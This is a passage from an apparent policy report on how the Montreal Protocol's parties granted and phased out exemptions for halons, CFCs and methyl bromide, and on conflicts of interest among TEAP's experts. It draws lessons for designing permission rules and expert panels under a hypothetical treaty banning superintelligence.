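Russia then got an exemption that others had not. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* shows 352 tonnes of halons for Russia in 1996, falling to 90 tonnes in 2000, the last year of the exemption. TEAP had recommended it for firefighting with halon 2402, which few countries outside the former Soviet bloc had used, so Western stocks of other halons were of little help to Russia. The parties applied the same four conditions as before, but the facts were different.

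### Inhalers for asthma

The first round for CFCs and solvents was much larger. The EPA received 20 applications and rejected several, including two that sought CFCs for servicing air conditioners. The United States nominated uses that included inhalers, a bonding process for the Space Shuttle, laboratory work and aerosol wasp killers. Governments together nominated more than 200 specific uses. In March 1994 TEAP recommended three kinds: inhalers, laboratory uses and methyl chloroform for the Shuttle. It found that every other nomination, including the wasp killers, failed at least one condition. By 2005 TEAP had added only one more kind of use to those it recommended, Russia's halon 2402.

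Metered-dose inhalers use a propellant to deliver drugs into the lungs of people with asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Nobody seriously doubted that patients needed them, but it was hard to judge when CFC-free versions would be ready, and the timing varied by drug and country.

The table gives the total CFC exemptions for each year, taken from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*. Most of the CFCs were for inhalers, but from 2007 the totals also include between 75 and 150 tonnes a year for Russia's aerospace industry.

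| Year | Tonnes of CFCs | Year | Tonnes of CFCs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 13,870 | 2006 | 2,039 |
| 1997 | 13,531 | 2007 | 1,928 |
| 1998 | 11,989 | 2008 | 937 |
| 1999 | 9,882 | 2009 | 682 |
| 2000 | 8,367 | 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2001 | 6,793 | 2011 | 1,263 |
| 2002 | 7,134 | 2012 | 908 |
| 2003 | 7,049 | 2013 | 696 |
| 2004 | 7,720 | 2014 | 532 |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 2015 | 258 |

The total halved by 2001, stayed near 7,000 tonnes for four years and then more than halved again in 2005. It jumped in 2010 because the Article 5 parties reached their own CFC phase-out that January and needed exemptions for the first time. Nine of them received one, led by China with 972 tonnes and India with 344. By 2013 only China and Russia still received exemptions.

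The yearly reviews did not always reduce the quantities. In 1994 TEAP recommended about 3,180 tonnes of CFCs for American inhaler makers for 1997, but the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's table lists the US exemption for that year as 4,659 tonnes. At their 1995 meeting, the parties considered further nominations for 1996 and later years, which probably explains the increase.

The four conditions also had a weakness when a use recurred every year. An exemption lasted as long as no substitute existed, so a company could keep its supply by not developing one. The parties responded by adding rules for inhalers, which the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009) collects.

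| Year of decision | New requirement for inhalers |
| --- | --- |
| 1996 | Companies must show that they are researching CFC-free alternatives, alone or with others |
| 2000 | Products approved after 2000 are not essential unless each meets the conditions on need and substitutes |
| 2003 | Governments must submit a plan, with an end date, for inhalers whose only drug is salbutamol, a common reliever |
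| 2004 | Governments should aim to hold no more than one year's supply of CFCs in stock |
| 2006 | Larger exporters to Article 5 parties must have a plan for moving those customers to CFC-free inhalers |
| 2007 | Companies must commit to reformulating each product, give a timetable and show that they are seeking approval for the new version |
| 2008 | The main rules apply to Article 5 parties too, with later dates |

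The 2000 rule stopped a new brand from relying on the general acceptance of inhalers as essential. Under the 2003 rule, a government that had not submitted its plan in time would get no CFCs for essential uses after the start of the 2005 meeting. At first, applicants had to show that no substitute was available. With these additions, they also had to show what they were doing to create one.

The EU's exemption fell from 3,928 tonnes in 2004 to 1,030 in 2005, and the American one fell from 2,975 to 1,902. The timing fits the 2003 decision, but it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from these rules, because drug regulators were approving CFC-free inhalers in the same years and companies had commercial reasons to launch them. The rules probably had the most effect on companies that already had a new product close to approval.

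Pressure to cut exemptions did not reduce Russia's CFC allowance for inhalers, which stayed at 212 tonnes a year from 2010 to 2014. China's fell every year over the same period, from 972 tonnes to 235.05 tonnes. The annex to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/2* records the amounts the parties granted both countries for 2014. Subtracting Russia's aerospace solvent from its total CFC exemption gives the 212 tonnes for each year.

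In that decision the parties noted "with concern" that Russia was behind in converting its inhaler production, urged it to speed up, and welcomed its statement that it would not apply again. TEAP had needed to add an addendum to its 2013 report with additional information on the Russian nomination, according to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat list of meeting documents. The parties still approved the exemption. Refusing it might have left Russian patients without inhalers, so a threat to refuse was not very believable.

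They also acknowledged that satisfactory alternatives existed for some of the drugs concerned. The annex gives one total for each country, without breaking it down by drug or listing the amount requested. The decision therefore doesn't show whether any of the CFCs went to drugs with satisfactory alternatives, or whether TEAP or the parties had reduced the requests. The last inhaler exemption, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*, allowed China 182.61 tonnes for 2015.

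### Russia's aerospace solvent

Russia's aerospace industry was still using CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, more than ten years after the phase-out. Russia sent its nomination for 2007 on 15 April 2006, about ten weeks late, so TEAP and its chemicals committee had no time for a detailed review. By the handbook's calendar, the nomination should have waited a year, but TEAP consulted the Russian government and advised that the parties might wish to grant a one-year exemption. The parties allowed 150 tonnes in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/8*, where they also expressed regret that the panel had lacked time.

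The parties also required Russia to give TEAP whatever technical detail it needed to complete its assessment, including a full explanation of why existing alternatives would not work. They called on Russia to consider buying CFC-113 from foreign stockpiles that TEAP had already located. In Russia's favour, its industry had cut its use from 241 tonnes in 2001 to 160 tonnes in 2006 as it moved to substitutes.

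A year later TEAP confirmed that adequate alternatives did not yet exist. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/14*, the parties authorised 140 tonnes for 2008 and, provided that TEAP identified no alternative that Russia could introduce by then, 130 tonnes for 2009. This condition was unusual among exemptions because a finding by the experts could have cancelled the permission without another decision by governments, though that seems never to have happened. Russia agreed to receive a small group of experts, nominated by TEAP and its committee, to look at its applications and recommend proven alternatives. In 2009 the parties again accepted that there was no adequate alternative, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/5* allowed 120 tonnes for 2010.

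After that the allowance fell more slowly than the parties wanted. They approved 100 tonnes for 2011 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/5*, where they noted the committee's recommendation of greater efforts to introduce alternatives. They approved 100 tonnes again for 2012 in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/3*, and asked Russia to get down to 75 tonnes by 2015 and to include a final phase-out plan, with an end date, in its next nomination.

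Russia then named 2016 as the final year. The parties allowed it 95 tonnes for 2013 (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIV/4*), 85 tonnes for 2014 (*Decision XXV/3*) and 75 tonnes for 2015 (*Decision XXVI/3*). The 2015 exemption was the last for aerospace and brought the total authorised over nine years to 995 tonnes.

Each of these decisions asked Russia to look further into importing CFC-113 from existing stocks, although the fourth condition allows new production only when stocks cannot meet the need. The decisions for 2012 and 2013 refer to CFC-113 "of the required quality", so the available material may not have been pure enough for aerospace work. If it was pure enough, the parties were allowing production that their own test ruled out. In the halon decisions, the parties had treated the existence of stocks as enough reason to refuse an exemption.

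### Permissions outside the yearly round

The Protocol has several other ways of allowing controlled substances, and most of them ask less of the user.

Laboratories have a standing exemption. From 1996 it covered small containers of very pure CFCs, methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride for work such as calibrating equipment and chemical analysis. It set no quantity for each country, and a chemist who used a few millilitres did not have to go through a government and a panel each year. The parties have renewed the exemption but can remove a use once they think laboratories have alternatives. From 2002 it no longer covered forensic fingerprinting, testing tar in road-paving materials or testing oil and grease in water. A laboratory that still needed the substance for one of these uses then needed a nomination from its government. China took this route for carbon tetrachloride to test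 water for oil, and the parties allowed it 80 tonnes for 2015, falling to 65 tonnes for 2018, the last entry in the exemption table.

In an emergency, the Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes for an essential use after consulting TEAP, without waiting for the next Meeting of the Parties. If possible, it transfers part of an exemption that another party already holds. The parties review the case at their next meeting and can act on it.

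Process agents are substances that help a chemical reaction along without ending up in the product. The parties keep a list of the industrial processes that may use them, with limits for the countries concerned. Four parties had this permission in 2014 and three of them reported their data, according to a compliance summary from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's Implementation Committee, which deals with compliance, was examining the fourth party's failure to report. (Methyl bromide has a separate critical-use exemption with a looser test.)

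The largest quantities need no exemption because the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstock, meaning a substance that a factory converts entirely into other chemicals. The same summary reports that four parties made about 170,000 tonnes of CFCs in 2014, more than 99 per cent of it as feedstock. The parties' CFC exemptions for that year totalled 532 tonnes. The negotiators excluded feedstock because they reasoned that little of it escapes into the air. This left most of the remaining production outside the ban, which is partly why the expert committees could judge exemptions case by case, a few dozen tonnes at a time.

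### What applicants had to prove

The EPA told American users in 1994 that "the burden of proof is on the nominating country" and that the parties would reject applications that failed to meet it. This held in the first two CFC and halon rounds. Governments had to make a case for each use, and most failed. On halons, the parties refused everything that TEAP had declined to recommend.

The short life of each exemption probably limits use as much as the paperwork does. A regulator that wants to withdraw an open-ended licence usually has to give grounds and may have to defend them in court, whereas the parties only have to let an exemption run out. A user that wants to continue has to apply again, answering the same questions and explaining why last year's obstacles are still there.

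The EPA's experience suggests that the prospect of refusal also discouraged applications. The agency received more than ten applications for halons in the first round and none in the second. Some users may instead have found enough stored halon, which the parties also wanted.

The applicant carries the burden of proof, but it also supplies nearly all of the evidence used to decide whether it has met that burden. An inhaler maker knows better than any committee how long it needs to reformulate a drug, and Russia's engineers knew which solvents they had tried on which parts. Committee members can ask questions, visit sites and draw on their own experience in the industry, but they do not run independent trials.

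The parties have also been stricter with new requests than with renewals. They rejected halon requests from a dozen governments and accepted only a few of the 200 uses nominated in 1993. Once they had accepted a use, they pressed the holder for smaller quantities and for plans and dates for ending it, and generally gave the holder time to do so. Both of Russia's long-running exemptions ended in a year that Russia had proposed.

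## Methyl bromide and a weaker exemption test

The record on CFCs and halons mostly supports the fourth premise, that the parties' judgements on exemptions have been reliable. The record on methyl bromide, a pesticide, fits this premise least well. The parties wrote a separate, looser test for it, and for the test's first year they approved about 16,000 tonnes, more than they ever allowed for CFCs in one year.

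### The critical-use test

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, fungi, weeds and the microscopic worms that attack roots. Growers of strawberries, tomatoes and peppers injected it into the soil before planting and covered the ground with plastic sheets. Millers and food companies used it to clear pests from buildings and stored goods. One treatment dealt with most pests, and a grower who gave it up might need a different replacement for each crop and soil.

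Some of the gas escapes and carries bromine to the stratosphere, where a bromine atom destroys roughly 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom. The gas is also toxic to the nerves and lungs, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024). Pesticide Action Network North America, a campaign group, cites a 1998 estimate that 70,000 children in California's strawberry region attended elementary schools at risk of exposure.

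The parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992. In 1997 they agreed that industrialised countries would end production and consumption in 2005, after a series of cuts, and that developing countries would do so in 2015. At the same meeting they adopted the test for exemptions, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. It is structured much like the test for essential uses in Decision IV/25, but sets a different standard of need.

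| | Essential uses | Critical uses of methyl bromide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Losing the substance would cause "a significant market disruption" |
| Who determines need | The parties, advised by TEAP | The nominating government |
| Substitutes | None that is feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, but a substitute must also suit the crop and local circumstances |
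| Emissions and stocks | Users minimise emissions, and stocks cannot meet the need | The same |
| Research on substitutes | Absent at first, added for inhalers in 1996 | Required from the start |

The decision instructs TEAP to review nominations against every condition except market disruption. So if a government determined that its strawberry growers would suffer a significant disruption, TEAP had no mandate to disagree. The parties could still refuse the exemption, but without an expert finding on that point. They also did not define "significant" or specify how large the disrupted market had to be.

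Under the older test, an applicant would have had to explain why society needed fumigated strawberry fields, which would have been difficult. Under the newer test, growers' own losses were enough to justify an exemption, provided no substitute would work.

The wording on substitutes also helped applicants, because an alternative that worked in Spain did not count against a Canadian nursery with different soil and rules. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says that its methyl bromide committee, when reviewing such cases, assumes an alternative must control pests well enough for growers to keep producing the same crop to existing market standards.

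The research condition was stricter than anything in the original essential-use test. An industrialised country has to show it has programmes to develop and introduce alternatives, and every applicant has to show an appropriate effort to get them approved by regulators. The emergency rule for methyl bromide is looser, though. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a government facing an emergency can use up to 20 tonnes after notifying the Secretariat and have the use reviewed afterwards, whereas an emergency essential use needs the Secretariat's permission first.

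### The dispute over the first exemptions

The parties began deciding on exemptions for 2005 at their November 2003 meeting in Nairobi. The United States asked for about 9,900 tonnes, or 39 per cent of its baseline (its 1991 consumption), and for 37 per cent for 2006. The treaty had limited industrialised countries to 30 per cent of their baselines since 2003, so the United States was asking for more in the first year after the phase-out than it was allowed in the year before.

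The parties could not agree on the nominations or on conditions for granting them. Beyond Pesticides, another campaign group, lists the committee's working procedures among the other unresolved items. A British minister later objected to large exemptions, telling Parliament that methyl bromide "should not be phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard, 2004). The European Commission (2004) attributed the demands for "far-reaching exemptions" to the United States and several other countries, including some of the EU's own members.

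The parties called their first extraordinary meeting to settle the matter, and delegates from 114 governments met in Montreal from 24 to 26 March 2004. They agreed on what the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) calls a "double-cap" compromise, with separate limits on use and production. A country could use more than 30 per cent of its baseline if the parties agreed that the uses were critical, but it could produce or import only 30 per cent and had to take the rest from existing stocks. The United States received permission to use about 8,900 tonnes, 35 per cent of its baseline, of which about 7,700 could be newly produced or imported. Ten other countries also received exemptions. The parties approved all the exemptions for only one year, although the United States had wanted them to cover more than one.

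Governments submitted further requests, and the parties approved more tonnage at their regular meeting that November. The final figures for 2005, from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, are below.

| Party | Tonnes nominated | Tonnes approved | Tonnes used, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 10,754 | 9,553 | 7,170 |
| European Union | 5,754 | 4,393 | 2,530 |
| Israel | 1,117 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
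| Japan | 748 | 748 | 547 |
| Four others | 331 | 267 | 205 (three countries) |
| Total | 18,704 | 16,050 | |

The parties approved 86 per cent of what governments requested. The amount approved for the United States was 37 per cent of its baseline, close to the original request that had caused the dispute. The Panel's summary tables list nominations and approvals but not the methyl bromide committee's recommendations for 2005, so they do not show how far the experts were responsible for the cuts.

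The figures give some reason to think that the parties approved too much. The EU used only 58 per cent of its allowance. Its governments may have exaggerated the need, or growers may have switched faster than anyone expected when the applications went in. The American figure is harder to interpret because it seems to cover only newly produced or imported material. US companies' inventories also fell by about 3,000 tonnes between 2004 and 2005, and some of that probably went to critical uses.

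Those inventories are the more serious problem. In 2004 American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than the whole US exemption for 2005. Under Decision IX/6, as under the older test, governments should permit new production only when existing stocks cannot supply enough. For the inventory figures, the Panel cites a September 2006 posting on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) website, which appeared more than two years after the Montreal meeting.

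In partial defence, the methyl bromide committee points out that stocks belong to private companies, which might not make them available to critical users, and that normal trade needs some material in reserve. But when governments nominated halon uses in 1993, the parties refused all of them, partly because stored halon was available. In 2004 the parties required the United States to draw on its methyl bromide stocks, but only for use above 30 per cent of its baseline.

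### The decline to 2.85 tonnes

The parties described critical-use exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations" in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, adopted at a second extraordinary meeting in 2005. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's totals for industrialised countries show how long the exemptions lasted.

| Year | Tonnes nominated | Tonnes approved | US part of the approved tonnage |
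| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 15,618 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 |
| 2016 | 270 | 270 | 235 |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 |

The EU received its last exemption for 2008. The United States received its last for 2016, for strawberries and dry-cured ham.

Methyl bromide exemptions fell faster than those for CFCs, despite the looser test. Eight years after each phase-out, the approved tonnage of methyl bromide had fallen by 96 per cent, while CFC exemptions were still more than half of their first-year level. But the two started from very different levels. The first CFC exemptions were only 1 or 2 per cent of what industrialised countries had once used, and went mainly to inhalers, which were slow to reformulate. The first American exemption for methyl bromide was more than a third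 of the baseline, so exemptions under the weaker test probably included many uses that growers could give up quite easily.

This is partly because the parties added conditions in 2004 that the original decision lacked. Governments with exemptions had to prepare national strategies for ending critical uses, avoid any increase in consumption except in unforeseen circumstances, and account for their stocks each year. The methyl bromide committee also used the latest exemption as the baseline for the next request and recommended smaller amounts where it found that growers had feasible alternatives. If a government's information was inadequate, the committee could ask for more and report that it was unable to assess the nomination.

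The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that some growers may have kept fumigating with methyl bromide made before the phase-out, so the falling totals do not prove that growers switched to alternatives at the same rate. The panel estimates that unreported stocks worldwide could still amount to about 1,000 tonnes.

By their own deadline in 2015, developing countries had replaced 91.5 per cent of the uses that the treaty controls. Only four of them, Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa, then received exemptions. The combined total peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016. The last of these exemptions allowed South Africa 19 tonnes for fumigating buildings in 2023, as recorded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9*.

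The final case was a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Canada's exemption had stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2015 to 2020. The provincial government would not accept the main chemical alternatives because of groundwater concerns, and the nursery found it difficult and expensive to expand soilless production. The lack of a substitute therefore resulted partly from the province's own rules. The parties allowed 3.857 tonnes for 2024 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/15* and 2.85 tonnes for 2025 in its *Decision XXXVI/8*. The committee had provisionally recommended the full amount for 2025. Canada promised not to apply for an exemption for 2026.

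It seems to have kept that promise, and nobody else appears to have applied. The 2025 exemption is the last entry in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions on critical-use exemptions*. The agenda for the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties in Kigali had no item on nominations, according to the Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026). The parties adopted 22 decisions there. The Secretariat's account of the meeting mentions no new exemption, but it does report that the methyl bromide committee will now normally report only every two years.

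### The quarantine exemption

These totals leave out quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which the treaty exempts from its limits on methyl bromide and which are now by far the largest exempted use. Quarantine treatments keep pests from spreading to places where they are absent or under official control, for instance on imported timber. Pre-shipment treatments are official fumigations done shortly before export. Governments have to report how much methyl bromide they use for these purposes, but they do not need a nomination, and the exemption has no cap or end date.

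Scoop's *Parties Move To Protect World's Vital Ozone Layer* cites expert estimates that the quantity was around 11,000 tonnes in 2002 and 18,000 in 2004, and says both were probably too low because some countries had not reported fully. The 2004 estimate was larger than all the critical-use exemptions approved for the following year combined. Governments have since reported roughly 10,000 tonnes in most years, several thousand times Canada's last exemption.

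The parties left these uses out partly because they feared that a shortage of fumigant would spread pests or stop trade. An exporter also has little choice if the importing country accepts only methyl bromide. But the EU banned the substance even for quarantine in 2010, and New Zealand and China have cut their consumption sharply over the past decade. India and Pakistan have increased theirs over the same period.

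In July 2026 the methyl bromide committee told governments that the world had phased out 62,000 tonnes, but that the amount in the atmosphere had stopped falling. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), the committee blamed quarantine and pre-shipment emissions, which continue although effective and safer alternatives exist. Quarantine users never had to justify their use every year, as critical-use applicants did for a few tonnes, and their consumption has fallen much less.

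### What a US court made of the parties' decisions

The first American exemption also led to a lawsuit over the legal force of the parties' decisions, which do not take effect in the United States by themselves. Section 604(d) of the Clean Air Act, cited in the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, lets the agency exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The agency issues a regulation for each exemption.

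The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged the regulation for 2005. It argued that the EPA had violated Decision IX/6 and the decisions taken in Montreal. It said the agency had failed to disclose the full stocks of methyl bromide, subtract them from new production or reserve them for critical users, and had authorised more than the feasible minimum.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit ruled against NRDC. The judges accepted that the group could sue, because the extra ozone loss might give a few of its members skin cancer. But they held that the parties' decisions on exemptions were not law that an American court could enforce. The Senate had approved the treaty and Congress had passed a law to carry it out, but neither had approved these later decisions. The court called the decisions "side agreements",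 which governments could enforce through negotiation. If the decisions were automatically law, Congress would have let an international body make rules for Americans. The judges chose an interpretation that avoided the constitutional questions this would raise.

After the ruling, American companies still faced limits on how much methyl bromide they could make. The treaty itself sets the zero limit, and Congress had written the 2005 phase-out into the Clean Air Act. The EPA had also stayed within the tonnage the parties approved. The dispute was about the conditions attached to that approval, especially the one on stocks. The Protocol expressly makes adjustments binding on all parties, but its article on methyl bromide has no such wording for exemption decisions.

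The parties decide whether to allow an exception to the treaty's limit, and a government that exceeds it has to answer to the others through the treaty's compliance procedure. Whether the exception's conditions are also binding in the sense that a citizen can enforce them depends on domestic law. In the EU, a regulation had already made the criteria in Decision IX/6 part of European law by prohibiting methyl bromide except for critical uses that met them (European Commission, 2006).

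The American ruling seems to have had little practical effect on methyl bromide, because the EPA kept following the parties' decisions. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), the regulation for that year's exemption, cites a consensus decision of the parties as its basis. But the ruling would have been a useful precedent for a government that wanted to ignore the conditions. If a superintelligence treaty relied on conditions set at later meetings, its members would need national laws that clearly required courts or regulators to apply them.

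### Capture or slow success

The sociologist Brian Gareau gives the most critical account of this record in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013). He argues that the Protocol moved from protecting the ozone layer as a precaution to protecting the profits of particular producers. He also says that Californian strawberry growers and the US government appealed to market disruption to keep using a profitable chemical, and challenged the methyl bromide committee's expertise when its findings were inconvenient. He contrasts this with CFCs, where large chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements. Many replacements for methyl bromide were farming methods or existing products, so its makers had less to gain from switching.

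Much of the evidence from the early years fits his argument. The wording of the test favoured growers, and the United States received 60 per cent of the tonnage approved for 2005 while its companies held large stocks. The parties also seem to have doubted that they always respected the experts' advice, since they stated in the decision on Canada's exemption for 2025 that all parties "should strive to respect" the committee's work.

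American power does not fully explain the exemptions. Israel received 97 per cent of what it requested for 2005 and Japan received 100 per cent, while the United States, which had more influence over the negotiations, received 89 per cent. These results suggest that the test was lenient towards any government that used it, and that the United States gained most because it had the most methyl bromide use to protect.

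The totals support a more favourable reading. In 2003 the United States might have ignored a flat refusal, and the parties kept it inside the treaty by granting a one-year exemption with a limit on production. Twelve years after the phase-out date, the American exemption was zero. If an exemption is meant to give users time to change without exempting them permanently, this one worked, at least outside quarantine uses.

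Gareau's account seems more accurate about the first exemptions, and the favourable account about the years after 2008. But nobody can tell from the totals how much sooner use would have ended under the essential-use test. A refusal might have ended it sooner, or it might have led the United States to break the limit openly. The fourth premise therefore holds only in part, because yearly review improved the judgements over time, but the first ones, which covered the largest quantities, were the least reliable.

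For a ban on superintelligence, the closest equivalent to Decision IX/6 would let a developer's home government determine that the ban was causing significant disruption to the country's AI industry. Experts could then review the rest of the application but not that finding. This condition would also become easier to meet as the industry grew, because a larger industry has more to lose. Drafters could avoid both problems by having the experts review every condition and leaving the applicant's commercial losses out of the test.

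AI regulators would have less room to correct a lenient first decision than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had. If the parties allowed American growers too much methyl bromide in 2005, they could allow less the next year, at the expense of some additional ozone loss. Permission to build a superintelligence might have consequences that a stricter decision the following year could not undo.

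## Who sits on the panels, and who should judge AI

Many of the experts who advise the parties on exemptions work for companies that make, use or replace the chemicals. TEAP needs their knowledge, and its rules are meant to limit their employers' influence. Choosing members for an AI panel would be harder, because the companies that would apply for permission to build superintelligence also employ many of the people best able to judge an application.

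### How TEAP's rules define independence

The current rules are in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs of each technical options committee appoint its other members, in consultation with TEAP and the experts' governments. About half of all members should come from Article 5 (developing) countries.

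Once appointed, members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. Nobody who currently represents a party may serve.

TEAP and its committees work by consensus and record minority views. They admit no observers to their meetings, and only members and people they designate may see the drafts. Outsiders can submit information in advance and comment on reports, and the committee's co-chairs have to reply. Closed meetings probably help engineers from rival companies speak freely, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether a member argued for an employer's product.

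A member has a conflict of interest if a reasonable person would think that a current interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity, or appears to, or gives someone an unfair advantage. The interests of a partner or dependant count too. The main rules are:

- Members declare their interests and the source of their funding every year, and report any material change within 30 days.
- They may withhold details for reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
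- A strong opinion is not a conflict. Nor is an interest that has ended or a job the member might one day apply for, though a pending application is.
- If consultation does not settle a dispute, three-quarters of TEAP's other members can recuse a TEAP member, which means barring that person from a defined area of work. A committee's co-chairs can recuse its ordinary members, who may appeal to TEAP.

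On a panel of 20, recusal takes 15 of the other 19 votes, so five members can block it. Oddly, TEAP can dismiss a member with only a two-thirds majority. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's primer, TEAP can also recuse a member from a decision but let them join the discussion, and even a fully recused member may answer questions.

The Secretariat publishes the members' declarations, which show how close some members are to the industry. One co-chair of the medical and chemicals committee is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs and several of their replacements, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*. AGC pays for his participation. Another co-chair works unpaid for an association of Chinese fluorochemical producers, and one member is an AstraZeneca manager who develops respiratory medicines. The refrigeration committee includes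 staff from the air-conditioning manufacturers Daikin, Trane and Carrier. It also has a member from Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business. She declares a proprietary interest because Chemours develops alternative refrigerants, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members*.

Some members have ties to governments instead. In 2025 one of TEAP's three co-chairs worked full-time for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which also funded her participation, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Co-chairs*. Her agency nominates American uses for exemptions, but she declared that she did not help develop significant US positions for the treaty's meetings.

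The system relies on members to describe their own interests accurately. In a 2025 declaration, a Carrier executive on the refrigeration committee stated under "financial interests" that she owned no shares in any company with an interest in the work, then listed Carrier stock under "other interests". She did disclose the shares, but the contradiction suggests that nobody checked the form closely.

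*Scientists flag conflicts of interest ahead of UN plastic and chemical talks* (2023) reports the advice that Andreas Schäffer and other scientists gave to governments negotiating a similar UN panel on chemicals. They recommended strict rules on financial and political conflicts of interest, without treating legitimate interests or biases as conflicts. They also recommended regular audits of the panel's work and as much transparency as possible. TEAP's rules make the same distinction between conflicts and opinions but do not provide for regular audits.

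### The argument over industry experts

Edward Parson gives the technology panels much of the credit in his history of the ozone treaty. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he explains why the panels needed industry. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. Rand put the maximum at 25 per cent and the Academy at 50 per cent, whatever the price. People who wanted deeper cuts could not show that such cuts were feasible, because the companies had the technical knowledge.

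The organisers of the first technology panel, in 1988, therefore recruited mainly from companies that used the chemicals. They formed separate groups for uses such as refrigeration, solvents and foams, and asked each group which changes would work. They excluded experts from CFC producers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction.

Companies had good reasons to send skilled people. The 1987 limits had already committed them to finding substitutes, and the groups let them work on shared problems with competitors, with protection from antitrust law. Parson thinks the mixture of interests kept the advice fairly honest. Companies selling substitutes wanted a fast transition, while companies using CFCs would bear the cost of one that was too fast. Members also knew enough about each other's technology to challenge exaggerated claims. The panel often reported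 that countries could cut further and faster than people had believed, and those judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious.

The IPCC has tended to recruit differently. When Parson was writing, about 15 years after the Protocol was signed, its reports on reducing emissions came mainly from researchers in universities, research institutes, governments and non-governmental organisations, with very few from companies. He found the reports too broad to help policymakers choose specific measures. This counts in favour of the ozone model where the question is technical and companies hold most of the evidence.

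Brian Gareau, the critic of the methyl bromide exemptions, gives less credit to the panels' design. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) describes how the large CFC producers benefited from the change. They could afford to develop and patent replacements, some of which earned up to ten times as much as CFCs, while the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. Industry also supplied most of the experts on the CFC panels, but Gareau thinks this did little harm because the companies' interests happened to coincide with the phase-out.

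The methyl bromide committee is his main evidence. From the start it included producers who had no alternatives to sell. When it wrote its first report in 1994, the manufacturers and many users pressed for a finding that no alternatives existed, then attacked the published version. Members accused each other of bad faith. In 1995 most of them thought a 50 per cent cut by 2001 was feasible, but the minority views ranged from a complete phase-out to a cut of a few per cent. The organisers said they had expected this kind of obstruction from the CFC producers but never experienced it after those companies joined.

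TEAP then recommended a smaller committee and asked those reviewing its members to consider whether the members' companies sold alternatives. By 1998 the committee was reporting that alternatives existed for 95 per cent of uses. The change in membership may have helped, though research on alternatives had also advanced. Gareau describes the committee as still divided more than a decade later, after the dispute over exemptions for American growers.

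Parson and Gareau reach different conclusions, but both think industry experts gave good advice on CFCs because some of their employers stood to gain from a phase-out. The methyl bromide committee worked under much the same arrangements without that incentive, and its advice was weaker and more contested. This suggests that a balance of interests matters more than the formal rules. Neither the CFC phase-out nor the largest methyl bromide exemptions tested the current conflict-of-interest rules, which came later.

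### Whether AI has a similar counterweight

According to Parson, an assessment of this kind works if the problem is hard enough for companies to benefit from solving it together, and if members have overlapping expertise but different interests. Companies also need a reason to take part, but not so much at stake that they spend the meetings competing for advantage.

AI safety probably meets the first of these conditions. Developers have similar difficulties in understanding and controlling their models, and a company that had to solve them to get a permit would have a reason to seek help.

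Members whose interests differ in a useful way would be harder to find. The nearest equivalent to the makers of CFC substitutes would be companies that sell narrower AI systems and would benefit if customers had to do without superintelligence. But the largest of these include the companies most likely to apply for permission.

Rival developers could also judge an application. Their engineers would have the expertise to find flaws in the applicant's safety case and a commercial reason to look for them. But they might exaggerate the flaws to delay a competitor, or overlook them to secure a lenient precedent for their own applications. The applicant would also hesitate to show them how its model worked. Members of the ozone panels became reluctant to share information when they thought a judgement would bring large gains or losses to particular companies, and few judgements could affect a company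 more than permission to build superintelligence.

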